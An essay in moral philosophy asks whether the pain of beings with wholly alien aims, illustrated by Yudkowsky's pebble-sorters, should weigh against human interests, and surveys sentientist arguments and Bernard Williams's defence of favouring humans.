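# Whether the Suffering of Beings with Alien Values Should Count Against Human Interests

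## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers who study moral status ask which beings matter for their own sake, and how much. Their usual cases are animals, human infants and people with severe cognitive impairments. All of these have much in common with the adults who judge them, since a dog wants food and company and an infant wants to be warm. A being with alien values might have nothing in common with humans except the capacity to suffer. The main moral theories disagree about whether its suffering should count when relieving it would set back human interests.

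Artificial intelligence has recently given the question practical importance. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) warn that AI developers could create systems whose aims threaten humanity, and could mistreat systems that merit moral consideration. They argue that if AI systems do merit it, avoiding both dangers at once will be extremely hard. Most of the philosophical difficulty has nothing to do with computers, though, and is easier to see with an invented species.

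### The pebble-sorters

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008) is a parable about a species, perhaps biological and perhaps synthetic, whose one passion is to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. The Pebblesorters cannot explain what makes a heap correct. They build heaps of 23 or 29 and find a heap of 8 absurd. The followers of a leader named Biko built heaps of 91, which later generations judged incorrect and scattered. Two countries fought a nuclear war over whether heaps of 1957 were correct, until a philosopher ended it by setting a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19. A human reader can work out that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles and that 1957 is 19 times 103, but hardly any human would care whether a heap is correct.

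Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, told his story to draw attention to people's assumption that intelligence brings human morality with it. His Pebblesorters similarly rush to build an intelligent machine because they assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see at a glance which heaps are correct. The story never mentions pain, so the pebble-sorter case adds the stipulation that pebble-sorters feel pain as humans do, from mild discomfort to agony, and that it feels just as bad to them.

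That stipulation settles whether the beings suffer, which is usually the first thing disputed in real cases. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on the moral status of AI, recounts the case of Jeffrey Lawson, a newborn whose doctor paralysed him for open-heart surgery and gave him no anaesthetic. The doctor told his mother that nobody had ever demonstrated that babies feel pain, a common opinion as late as the 1980s. Nobody can give that answer about the pebble-sorters, because they are in pain by stipulation, so the only question left is the moral one of whether their pain should count against human interests.

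The stipulation is still awkward, because a creature that feels pain as humans do presumably wants it to stop, and so shares at least one wish with humans. Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters also eat, mate and trade, and they felt some regret when they scattered old heaps that were works of art. But their philosophers hold that the only justified reason to eat is to sort pebbles. Extended to pain, the doctrine would be that the only justified reason to treat a wound is so the patient can sort pebbles again. Humans and Pebblesorters therefore share some reflexes and means, but almost none of the aims those means serve.

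Three variants of the case set the interests of pebble-sorters against those of humans.

- Variant A: a pebble-sorter is in agony, and a human can end the agony at the cost of getting a headache.
- Variant B: a human and a pebble-sorter are in equal pain, and there is only enough medicine for one of them.
- Variant C: the pebble-sorters can flourish only if humans lose the planet.

In variant A, the stakes are so unequal that a person who refuses to help must either give the alien's pain almost no weight or deny that anyone has to help strangers. In variant B, the stakes are equal, so the only difference is whose pain it is. Variant C is more complicated because flourishing includes the success of the pebble-sorters' projects as well as freedom from pain, and humans stand to lose far more than comfort.

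### Patients, agents and weights

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. A pebble-sorter is a moral patient if leaving it in agony is wrong because of what the agony is like for it. Philosophers also speak of moral status, moral standing or moral considerability. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses Kant's remarks on animals to show why "for its own sake" matters. One reading of Kant is that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it breeds habits that later hurt humans. A law against tormenting pebble-sorters might be justified in the same way, and it would then protect them without treating them as moral patients.

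Moral theories differ on what it means for an interest to matter. Utilitarians judge acts by the total welfare they produce, so they count the pebble-sorter's pain along with everyone else's. Non-utilitarians hold that a moral patient gives others reasons for action that are independent of this total and may conflict with it. On their view, someone who ignores those reasons wrongs the pebble-sorter, which is a further objection beyond having made the world worse.

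A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A baby is the standard example of a moral patient that is not an agent. Pablo (2022) uses this example in an Effective Altruism Forum entry, explaining that a baby cannot judge right from wrong, but those who can should care about its well-being. Pebble-sorters are harder to classify. They change their conduct when an argument persuades them, as the end of the war over 1957 shows, but their arguments are about heaps. The parable does not settle whether a pebble-sorter could treat a human's pain as a reason to act.

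Moral weight is how much a being's interest counts when it conflicts with another being's. If someone gives the medicine to the human even when the pebble-sorter's pain is twice as bad, and her choice depends only on how she weighs the two pains, she gives alien pain less than half the weight of human pain.

The proviso about other reasons matters because a preference for one being over another is poor evidence of unequal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other possible explanations. First, one being may have more at stake. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold that death is much worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals, so both see a stronger reason to save a human than to save a rabbit, and that reason alone is compatible with the two having equal status. Second, the chooser may have a special tie to one of them. It may be worse for a parent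 to kill her own child than to kill a stranger's, though nobody concludes that the two children differ in status. Variant B rules out unequal stakes by making the pains equal, but it does not rule out special ties, and much of the disagreement about it is over whether shared humanity is such a tie.

### Suffering, welfare and alien values

Suffering is experience that feels bad to the one who has it, so it differs from an unmet goal. A pebble-sorter suffers when it burns its hand, but not when its finest heap collapses in a distant storm and it never finds out. If it does find out and grieves, the grief is suffering too. Alien values can change what makes a being suffer, but the suffering is no less real because its cause looks strange to a human.

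Welfare is broader than suffering. It is how well or badly a being's life goes for that being. *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, a paper in the philosophy of welfare, connects it to questions such as whether someone has a life worth living or is better off than somebody else. A pebble-sorter kept drowsy and comfortable in a cell with no pebbles may have low welfare without suffering. The definition doesn't settle whether it does, because theories of welfare disagree about whether anything besides experience can make a life go badly.

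One being may owe another more than concern for its welfare. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* draws on Warren Quinn's distinction between a morality of humanity, in the sense of being humane, which concerns promoting others' welfare, and a morality of respect, whose demands do not all aim at welfare. Ending a pebble-sorter's agony would fall under the morality of humanity, while taking its pebbles without asking might violate the morality of respect even if the loss did it no harm.

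Alien values are basic aims that overlap little with any human aims. For example, a being might want heaps containing a prime number of objects for their own sake. If it wanted them as a way to impress its neighbours, its basic aim would be an ordinary human one.

### Alien, hostile and unfeeling

A being with alien values can be a good neighbour, though people easily hear "alien" as "hostile". One source of this confusion is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which kills everyone because their bodies are useful material. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith separates the strange goal from the killing by imagining a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and meticulously law-abiding, and they mainly want to use their own resources to make paperclips, which they stack in neat boxes in their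 backyards. Their neighbours have no more to fear from them than from stamp collectors. Carlsmith contrasts them with sadists who would use a backyard as a torture chamber. The sadists are hostile even though their motive, cruelty, is thoroughly familiar in humans.

Beings with harmless values can still come into conflict with humans. In variant C, the pebble-sorters may bear humans no ill will, but both species need the same planet. Carlsmith distinguishes defending oneself against an aggressor from competing with someone who would use the same resources differently, and he thinks the first justifies force in ways that the second does not.

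People may also get the impression that a being with alien values feels nothing. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett discusses the argument some people make that AIs aligned with human preferences are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones. He guesses that the intuition behind this argument often comes from the stock image of the paperclip maximizer. He cites his own Twitter poll as evidence that the image shapes opinion about the value of unaligned AI, but the poll is weak support. Whatever the poll shows, what a being wants and whether it feels anything are separate facts.

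In *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, Ladak (2023) reviews several thought experiments about beings that cannot suffer. Shelly Kagan imagines a civilisation of alien robots that have complex aims and make plans but have no conscious experience. A scientist from Earth captures one of them for dissection, and its mother begs for its release. Kagan thinks dissecting it would be monstrous, but Ladak replies that the story is so emotional that it is hard to tell which feature produces this reaction. The robots have recognisable concerns, such as a mother's concern for her child, but no feelings, which makes them nearly the opposite of the pebble-sorters, who have feelings but concerns that no human shares. David Chalmers adds the philosophical Vulcan, a creature that is conscious but has no pleasure, pain or other good or bad feeling. A Vulcan cannot suffer in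 the sense defined above, but Chalmers thinks it would matter morally about as much as a human being does.

### Three questions that people run together

With those terms in place, the topic divides into three questions.

- Does the being's suffering count at all?
- How much does it count against human interests?
- Should humans want the being to get what it values?

According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, theories of moral status specify which entities matter, in what sense, and how much. Such a theory can leave open whether anyone should welcome a being's success, because that question concerns the worth of the being's aims.

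Even if everyone agrees that the pebble-sorter's agony counts, we can infer almost nothing about what they would do without knowing how much weight they give it. Let *w* be the weight of its pain relative to equal human pain, and assume for illustration that the agony in variant A is a thousand times as bad as the headache. People who go by weighted pain alone should then accept the headache as long as *w* is greater than one thousandth, so someone who sets *w* at 1 and someone who sets it at one hundredth would both accept it. They would disagree in variant B. With *w* at 1, both sufferers have an equal claim to the medicine, and a coin toss would do. With *w* at one hundredth, the human gets the medicine, and would keep getting it until the pebble-sorter's pain was a hundred times as bad.

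The weight of a pebble-sorter's suffering may also depend on whether a human causes it or only declines to help. Many non-utilitarians recognise a highest degree of moral status, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls full moral status. There is a very strong presumption against killing a being with this status or directly causing it to suffer. On some accounts there is also a weaker reason to help it. A human who thought pebble-sorters had full moral status could therefore decline the headache in variant A and still think it gravely wrong to cause the same agony to avoid a headache.

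People can also accept a moral principle without acting on it. Carlsmith observes that slaveholders knew their slaves were conscious, and that most people will admit that pigs on factory farms feel pain. Some people told him that eating meat was wrong but that they did it anyway. These examples give little reason to expect that humans would do much about the pebble-sorters' pain, even if they agreed that it counts.

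Whether the pebble-sorters' aims have any worth remains equally open. A doctor who ends the agony in variant A has a reason to find an analgesic but, so far, no reason to build a heap of 101 pebbles. In variant C, someone could give full weight to every pain the pebble-sorters feel and still think a planet covered in prime-numbered heaps is wasted, because a being can deserve sympathy without having aims that others should welcome. Her concern for their pain would not by itself lead her to want them to have their heaps.

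Carlsmith thinks that other agents' preferences deserve some weight in themselves. On his view, humans should help beings with different values on those beings' own terms when doing so requires little sacrifice, but need not adopt their values. By that standard, a human should give a spare pebble to a being that wants one, but giving it the planet would require a much stronger argument.

Someone who finds the heaps pointless may also fall into the reverse confusion and assume that the pebble-sorter's pain doesn't matter either. Some philosophers do tie moral concern to shared values or shared membership, but they have to argue for the connection, because a burn hurts the pebble-sorter just as much whether or not its heaps have a point.

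Philosophers fall roughly into three camps on these questions. The first includes many adherents of sentientism, the view that the capacity for good or bad experience is what makes a being a moral patient. They hold that equal suffering counts equally whoever feels it, and that anyone who disagrees must point to a relevant difference between the sufferers. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza call this demand the Difference Test in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. The second camp grants that the pebble-sorter's pain counts but holds that humans may still put humans first, either because they share a special tie or because membership of the species itself adds weight. The third holds that moral claims belong to the members of a moral community, meaning those who recognise claims on one another under shared norms. On this view, a pebble-sorter outside every such community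 may have no claim on humans, however badly it suffers.

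## The view that suffering counts equally whoever feels it

*All Animals Are Equal* (Singer, 1974) quotes at length a passage that the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote when British colonies still held slaves. Bentham noted that the French had already seen that black skin is no reason to leave a human being at the mercy of a tormentor. He thought people might one day recognise that the number of a creature's legs is an equally bad reason. He then asked whether reason or speech could mark the boundary instead, and pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. He concluded that what matters is whether a being can suffer.

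Sentientists often begin from this passage, but it leaves open how much weight a being's suffering should get. In his 1825 *Letter to the editor of the Morning Chronicle*, Bentham saw no objection to painful medical experiments on "dogs and other inferior animals" if they had a fair prospect of benefiting mankind, but he condemned causing pain to any being without the prospect of a greater good. Bentham's own view doesn't settle the matter, because someone who weighs a dog's pain equally could accept such experiments when the benefit is large enough, and so could someone who gives it less weight. The case for equality needs further premises, and the clearest ones come from Henry Sidgwick and Thomas Nagel.

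### From "it hurts" to "it counts equally"

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) holds that a person's good on the whole is made up of the good of the different moments of their life, and that we have no reason to care less about a moment merely because it comes later. He thinks universal good is made up in the same way of the goods of all human or sentient beings. He finds it self-evident that no individual's good matters more than another's from "the point of view" of the universe, unless more good is likely to come about in one case. It seems to him arbitrary and unreasonable to leave any sentient being's pleasure out of the sum.

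Sidgwick also proposes a rule about the burden of proof. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, A may treat B in that way only if some difference in their natures or circumstances is a reasonable ground for it. The Difference Test has much the same requirement. Sidgwick admits that his rule gives incomplete guidance, since it does not specify which differences are reasonable grounds.

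Nagel imagines a patient in a burns ward who understands why he and his groaning neighbour each have a reason to take a painkiller for their own pain, but asks why the neighbour's pain should give him any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel thinks the question is crazy. The neighbour's pain is just as awful as the patient's own, and that gives the patient a reason to want it relieved. In his view, pain gives both an agent-relative reason, which only the sufferer has, and an agent-neutral reason, which anybody has.

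Put together, these ideas yield an argument in six steps.

1. A being in pain has a reason to want the pain to stop.
2. It has that reason because of how the pain feels.
3. Anyone else who can grasp how the pain feels therefore also has a reason to want it to stop.
4. Pains that feel equally bad give equally strong reasons, unless there is a relevant difference between the sufferers.
5. Differences in species, intelligence or aims are not relevant, because they do not change how bad a given pain feels.
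6. Equal pains therefore count equally, whoever feels them.

The sufferer's values stop mattering at step 2. A human with a toothache can know that she wants it to stop without considering her other goals, and so can a pebble-sorter. The pebble-sorter may also want it to stop because the pain makes it sort badly. Humans may have no sympathy with that second reason, but the tooth would hurt just as much without it. A pebble-sorter philosopher might insist that only sorting justifies treating a toothache, but Nagel would answer that even an outside observer can see that someone has a reason to keep a hand off a hot stove.

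Nagel does not treat everything a being wants this way. He doesn't think people who long to run twenty-six miles without stopping are irrational, but he can understand their reasons only from within a system of values completely alien to him. The desire for correct heaps is presumably similar. Pain is different because nobody has to adopt a project to want pain to end.

His argument covers only fairly simple pains, those that do not depend on desires whose value is open to question. This includes a toothache but probably not grief over a scattered heap. A sentientist who wants to count the grief needs a broader premise, such as the one Rachels (1998) defends in *Hedonic Value*. He argues that unpleasant experiences are unpleasant in themselves, so their importance doesn't come from any outside motive, and that everyone has as much basic reason to promote another's pleasure and relief as their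 own. On that premise, the grief counts in proportion to how much it hurts, even if the heap was worthless.

Critics of Nagel dispute step 3. Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that even if everyone's pains are equally awful, it does not follow that they are bad for everyone. Nagel would first have to show that the awfulness is itself agent-neutral. In the terms the philosopher Christine Korsgaard uses to discuss Nagel, the leap is from "good for" someone to "good absolutely". Sidgwick had found a similar gap in John Stuart Mill's argument that general happiness is desirable because each person desires his own. A collection of desires, each for a different person's happiness, is not a desire for the happiness of all. Sidgwick filled the gap with the principle he considered self-evident. Nagel too says that he finds the badness of pain self-evident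 and that he can offer little more certain to support it.

Nagel grants that his opponents do not contradict themselves. He thinks they end up somewhere very odd, though, since they must hold that a man with a headache has a reason to take an aspirin while there is no reason for him to have one. Readers who find that acceptable will not be moved. But their doubt applies to human strangers as much as to pebble-sorters. If a pebble-sorter's burn gives a human no reason to help, merely because it is someone else's burn, then neither does the burn of the man in the next bed. Anyone who wants to help the man and ignore the alien needs some other ground. (Whether such reasons exist independently of human attitudes is a question about moral realism, and a separate one.)

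### Equal consideration is not equal treatment

Singer calls the resulting principle equal consideration of interests. It requires giving the same weight to like interests, whoever has them, but it does not require giving everyone the same things. A pig cannot vote, so a right to vote would be meaningless for it. For the same reason, a feminist can defend a woman's right to an abortion without claiming one for men. The principle applies to a mouse because the mouse would suffer if tormented, but not to a stone, because nothing that happens to a stone affects its welfare.

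The principle does not depend on all beings having equal abilities. Singer points out that humans differ in intelligence, moral capacity and even sensitivity to pain, and that a society ranking people's interests by whether their IQ was above or below 100 would be hardly better than a racist one. He concludes that equality is a rule about how to treat people, so it would still hold if they were found to differ in every measurable way.

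In a hospital that admits both species, equal consideration could therefore mean treating patients differently. The drug that numbs a human might poison a pebble-sorter, and a tray of pebbles by the bed might calm a pebble-sorter but only puzzle a human. If the human is a surgeon whose burnt hand keeps her from operating on ten people, the staff have a good reason to treat her first, and they would have the same reason to treat a pebble-sorter surgeon first.

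The surgeon example also helps answer a subtler challenge from Steinbock (1978). In *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, she notes that Singer allows people to value a normal human life above an animal's but insists that they weigh the suffering of the two equally. She doubts that these judgements can be separated. She argues that people value human lives for certain capacities, which nobody can exercise while in severe pain, and that human suffering is therefore more deplorable than comparable animal suffering. A sentientist can accept most of this and still resist the conclusion. A person whose pain stops her from thinking or working suffers two losses, the pain and the lost activity, and equal consideration counts both. The lost activity is no reason to give the pain itself more weight. Counting it may not favour humans anyway, since agony also stops a pebble-sorter from doing what it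 lives for.

### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Steinbock mainly disputes step 5. She agrees with Singer that nobody may ignore a being's suffering, but she thinks some differences between humans and other animals justify giving human interests more weight. Humans can take responsibility for what they do. They can also reciprocate, because they can see someone else's need as a reason to help and act on it, whereas nobody can persuade the rats in a house that they are treating its owners unjustly. Humans also want self-respect, which includes pursuing their own purposes and not being used as a means to someone else's.

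Singer's answer to appeals of this kind is often called the argument from marginal cases. It challenges the claim that a being's pain counts for less because the being lacks intelligence or moral agency. Newborn babies lack both. Someone may reply that babies will acquire them, so Singer turns to people with severe and permanent cognitive disabilities, some of whom have less capacity for reasoning or moral choice than some animals. If lacking these capacities made pain count for less, these people's pain would count for less too, which hardly anyone will accept. Singer puts the same challenge to scientists who defend animal experiments because they save lives, by asking whether they would be prepared to use a human baby without parents instead, supposing that many people would otherwise die.

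The philosopher Stanley Benn defended favouring humans by appealing to what is normal for a species. Rationality is the human norm, he argued, so exploiting a person who falls short of it is unfair, much as stealing from a blind man is, whereas a dog that cannot reason has no deficiency to exploit. Singer asks readers to rewrite Benn's passage with two races in place of the two species and a high IQ in place of rationality. The passage then becomes a defence of favouring every white person over every black person on the basis of group averages, even though many individuals do not fit them. The substitution shows that a group's norm is a poor guide to what an individual is owed, but not that species is as irrelevant as race, which Singer's opponents dispute.

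Steinbock has a better reply to the IQ example. The capacities she cites set a minimum, so among people who meet it, the cleverer do not count for more. But some humans fall below any minimum that excludes chimpanzees, and she doubts that anyone will find a morally relevant difference between them and chimpanzees of similar capacities. She appeals instead to a special obligation to care for disabled members of one's own species, and to the thought "That could be me". She admits that her horror at experiments on such people may not be a moral emotion.

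This concession matters because her defence now rests on how a being is related to the person judging, rather than on what the being can do. The argument from atypical humans has no force against an appeal to relationship, or against Bernard Williams's reply to Singer that being human can be a reason in its own right. It proves only that lacking intelligence or moral agency does not by itself make a being's pain count for less.

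The case for pebble-sorters only partly depends on that result. They build cities and argue about arithmetic, so nobody could dismiss them as stupid, and Steinbock allows that chimpanzees with language might have the concepts that altruism requires. Pebble-sorters differ from us in their aims, and the argument from atypical humans lacks a matching example. Babies want warmth and company, as do most people with severe cognitive disabilities, and there is no familiar human who feels pain but shares no human aims. An opponent could therefore grant everything Singer says about capacities and still hold that some minimum of shared concern is necessary. To reply, sentientists have to rely on step 5 itself and ask how a wish for 23 pebbles could make a toothache matter less.

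### Whether bad aims reduce a being's claim to relief

Retributivists, who hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, may think that some aims affect how much a person's suffering counts. Suppose a torturer and his victim have equally bad toothaches and the dentist has one dose of anaesthetic. Many people would give it to the victim without hesitation. Retributivists may add that others have less reason to relieve the torturer's pain, and perhaps none. If wicked aims can weaken a claim to relief, someone might think that pointless aims can too.

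Utilitarians reject the premise. Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* considers a man who enjoys the thought of his enemy's pain and holds that even "this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good", although its consequences may be terrible. *A Table of the Springs of Action* likewise holds that exemption from any sort of pain is good in itself. A later chapter of the *Introduction* accordingly treats all punishment as an evil, justified only if it prevents a greater one. Punishment is wrong, for example, when there is no harm to prevent or when it could not prevent the harm. Refusing a peaceful pebble-sorter anaesthetic for a toothache because of its values would be wrong on both grounds, since building heaps harms nobody and the pain is unlikely to change what the creature values.

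None of this will persuade retributivists, who already disagree with Bentham about punishment. But they usually hold that someone deserves punishment only if they are responsible for a wrong, and loving prime-numbered heaps is not a wrong. A pebble-sorter that cannot act on moral reasons is no more to blame for ignoring human interests than the rats in Steinbock's example are. One that can act on them may deserve blame for what it does. The leaders who started a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 might deserve a great deal of blame, as human leaders would for the same act.

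A harder case is a being whose basic aim is other creatures' pain but who has never acted on it. Some people think such a character forfeits sympathy even without a crime. A retributivist who agrees could give less weight to a sadistic alien's toothache, but would have to treat a sadistic human the same way. The pebble-sorter wishes nobody harm, so even this stricter idea of desert gives no reason to discount its suffering.

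### How much the view asks of humans

The other common objection is that equal consideration demands too much. Suppose ten billion pebble-sorters have toothaches and a human dentist can cure each one in five minutes. If every toothache is worse than five minutes of lost leisure, and each counts as much as her own would, she seems obliged to spend the rest of her life treating pebble-sorters.

Sidgwick replies that someone who aims at everyone's good should still, in practice, look after mainly a limited number of people, generally those closest to her. A person's duty is also weaker where she is less certain what would help. Humans know little about pebble-sorter teeth, so they would often do more good by helping other humans. But this reply depends on the facts, and it would be much weaker if the dentist discovered a cheap cure she could send to the whole species.

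A stronger reply separates how much suffering counts from how much people must sacrifice to relieve it. Nagel, for example, treats how far people may put their own interests first as a further question. Perhaps nobody has to give up more than a tenth of her time for others. That limit would also protect the dentist from the demands of ten billion human strangers, and it gives her no reason to spend the tenth on humans first. The objection is therefore a good reason to look for a limit on sacrifice, but not to discount alien pain.

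Harms that others impose on humans are harder to deal with. Bentham accepted painful experiments on dogs for the sake of human medicine. If human and pebble-sorter pain have equal weight and only the total matters, pebble-sorter doctors could justify painful experiments on humans in the same way. A sentientist can block this justification by adding rights against such use, provided she gives them to pebble-sorters as well.

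Steinbock also thinks the view gives the wrong answer when a child and a dog are both starving. People would admire a Catholic charity that fed all hungry children in the order they arrived, but not someone who did the same with children and dogs. Singer could reply that a child usually has more to lose, which would explain much of this reaction. Steinbock also warns against relying on such feelings, recalling that Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery. Higher stakes can't explain a preference for the human in variant B, though, so anyone who still feels strongly that the human should get the medicine really does disagree with sentientism.

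### Concern for alien minds without surrender to them

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky are a counterexample to a different worry, that people who take alien suffering seriously will be too ready to step aside for alien minds. They want developers to stop building superintelligent AI for the foreseeable future because they expect it to kill everyone. Yet in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds whose "values are nothing like our own".

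They see no conflict between the two positions. They think the killing of humanity would be a tragedy in its own right, doubt that such an AI would be conscious, and expect that even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. The AI would also probably take resources that other civilisations, including alien ones, could have used, so they can oppose handing it the future partly for the sake of aliens.

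Soares and Yudkowsky do not commit themselves to giving all suffering equal weight, and their reasons depend on predictions about AI that would not apply to a gentle, sentient species of pebble-sorters. But their position shows that someone can care about a being's suffering and still refuse it power, much as a doctor can treat a prisoner's wound and leave the cell door locked.

### The verdicts on variants A, B and C

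In variant A the human should accept the headache, a sacrifice small enough to fall within any sensible limit on what morality can demand. Sidgwick thought an ordinary person asked a similar question would say without hesitation that it is wrong to seek one's own happiness if doing so is certain to sacrifice another human being's greater happiness. The sentientist applies the same judgment when the other party belongs to a different species.

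In variant B the doctor may toss a coin or treat whoever arrived first. She may favour one patient if that patient's recovery would help other sufferers, but not on the grounds that one patient is human or that the other will return to its pebbles.

The answer to Variant C depends on details the case leaves out. If the pebble-sorters would only go without their heaps, while humans would lose their homes and many would die, the humans should keep the planet. If the pebble-sorters would live in agony anywhere else, and outnumbered humans a thousand to one, a sentientist who goes by total suffering would have to give them the planet. A sentientist who also believes in rights might hold that the humans may stay because they already live there, as long as she would also let pebble-sorters keep their own planet if a thousand times as many desperate humans needed it.

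## The view that humans may put humans first

Many people would give the medicine in variant B to the human because they think a human may side with a human, not because they think the pebble-sorter's pain is unreal or trivial. Steinbock resorted to a similar idea when she appealed to a special obligation towards disabled members of one's own species. The English philosopher Bernard Williams made siding with humans the central topic of *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published after his death in 2003.

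### Important to us

Williams thinks that Renaissance humanists, Luther and Bertrand Russell all wrongly supposed that the universe has a scale on which humans could score high or low. The humanists ranked humans high. Luther thought humans were wretched, but he also thought their wretchedness was a central concern of God. Russell dwelt on the vastness of the universe and gave humans a vanishingly small importance in it. Williams seems to prefer the attitude of Frank Ramsey, who said he was less impressed by the size of the universe than some of his friends were.

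Without such a scale, humans are neither more nor less important than other creatures from the standpoint of the universe. But they are more important to us, and Williams thinks that is all people need to mean when they put humans first.

A critic of this view can ask for a reason to put humans first. "Because he's white" is a bad reason to hire someone, and "because she's human" seems to be the same kind of reason, applied to a larger group. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, writes that animal ethicists commonly hold that speciesism is immoral for the same reason as racism.

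Williams replies that racists seldom offered race alone as a reason. They discriminated without giving reasons until someone challenged them, and then claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. Those claims would have been relevant to who should get a job or a vote, but they were false, and they helped maintain the system. People who give "it's a human being" as a reason do so openly and usually add nothing to support it. If they hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking how intelligent the victims are.

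Appealing to human language, culture and technology would not do much to justify putting humans first either. It is hard to see why having these would make it all right to eat pigs but not people, unless it is simply better for culture to flourish than for pigs to do whatever they do. Williams thinks "simply better" brings back the idea that the universe has its own scale of value. He adds that if any evolutionary development is amazing, it is the proliferation of insects.

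Williams also argues that a white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. But he says this is the only question there could be about other animals, because they cannot ask for a justification or understand one.

Williams admits that these contrasts don't prove that preferring humans is morally acceptable. They prove even less about pebble-sorters, since a sick pebble-sorter might ask why the human is getting the medicine. Williams recognizes this, and says that if intelligent aliens arrived, anyone who thought the only question was how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

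### Turning the demand for reasons on the critics

Singer thinks it is more serious to kill a person, meaning a self-aware being with a sense of its own future, than to kill other animals. Williams asks why self-awareness should be morally relevant when being human is not. One possible answer is that we prize self-awareness, but we prize humanity too. Another is that a world with self-aware beings is simply better, but this relies on the cosmic scale of value that Williams rejects.

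Ned Hettinger objects, in teaching notes titled *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, that critics of speciesism don't need the universe's point of view either. A woman who says a pig's pain matters as much as her own is also speaking as a human being about what is worth caring about. This seems right, and Williams's defenders can accept it. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, says Williams's only real argument against someone who values sentience and not humanity as such is that her values have no firmer foundation than his. If so, Williams's argument puts the two sides on the same footing but doesn't refute the sentientist.

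Williams has a separate argument about suffering, aimed at the imaginary ideal observer that many utilitarians use to correct human bias. This observer knows everything, favours nobody and takes on all suffering equally. Animals inflict a great deal of suffering on one another, so people who followed the observer would have to ask whether they should be policing nature, and Williams thinks there is something crazy about that idea.

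His deeper objection is to the observer's state of mind. Williams thinks that feeling the pain of every living creature as vividly as one's own, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on that experience would annihilate the planet, along with any other planet that contained as much pain. He says our inability to care equally about all suffering is "a condition of our existence and our sanity".

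Singer and Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist who published a long critique of the essay in 2010, both answered that Williams had left out happiness. Singer said that only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who also took in everyone's pleasures to want the world destroyed. Grau replies that an observer who resembled a human being at all would find the suffering unbearable, however much joy came with it. He compares this to the question in *The Brothers Karamazov* of whether anyone would agree to build a happy world on the torture of one child.

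Grau may be right about the observer, but the doctor in variant B doesn't need one. She can treat her two patients' pains as equally urgent without going mad. Williams gives good reason to think nobody could feel all the world's suffering equally, but a rule for weighing two pains doesn't require that. Nagel's argument only requires weighing the pain of two people, such as a burns patient and the man in the next bed.

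### The benevolent managers

Williams ends with a series of imaginary aliens. If some came to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should defend ourselves. Others might be kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seethe with what look like worms, and might want to live closely with us. In the hardest case, the aliens are reasonable, benevolent and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture is destabilising, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

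Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, much as a small nation might when a larger one wants to assimilate it. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to one's species, under a banner such as "Defend humanity". He says the main lesson of the story is that we already have this ethical concept. We use it whenever we give a human being special consideration because she is human. We rarely spell it out, because no other creature we know can appeal to its own species in the same way.

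Williams then supposes that humans and aliens have to live together and that the moral principles they share count against human prejudices. He grants that the collaborators would be right in that case. But the aliens might conclude that humans are beyond reform and that this part of the universe would be better off without them. Collaborators who objected to this could not be sure that their objection wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

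Singer says he is on the side that does what is right. He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever conclude that removing humanity was the only option. If it really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, though, he thinks we should reject the instinct to side with our species. Savulescu says self-interest could give people reason to resist even if resisting violated their moral duty. Grau thinks this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether an impartial morality could justify resistance.

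Some impartial moralities can justify resisting the managers, who plan to alter people's minds without their consent and later perhaps to kill them. A sentientist who believes in rights can object to both, and would object just as strongly if humans did the same to pebble-sorters. The story is therefore much more awkward for people who judge only by total welfare than for people who think species is irrelevant. Resisting pebble-sorters is also easier to justify than resisting the managers, because pebble-sorters would be taking the planet for the sake of heaps and not for any principle that humans share.

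### Racial loyalty and the biology of species

Savulescu thinks the contrast between racism and favoring humans depends on how racists happen to have argued. A racist could give up his false claims about intelligence and simply side with his own race. Grau answers that Williams was describing how racism has actually worked, not how it must work. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer the racist who openly prefers his own race, and whose preference has the same form as the one Williams defends. Williams himself compares loyalty to the species with ethnic loyalty, and he acknowledges the lies and violence that often go with such loyalties. Hettinger asks which group loyalties are acceptable, and Williams offers no general test for deciding.

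Jeff McMahan, who wrote his doctorate under Williams, had long assumed that Williams must have good arguments against vegetarians. In the memoir *Bernard Williams*, McMahan calls Williams's essay a profound disappointment or perhaps, given his own views, a great relief. He suggests judging a tie by how much moral significance it has. He thinks being someone's parent matters a great deal, but sharing a citizenship gives an individual hardly any extra reason to help one stranger over another. He puts shared species at the weak end, with shared race.

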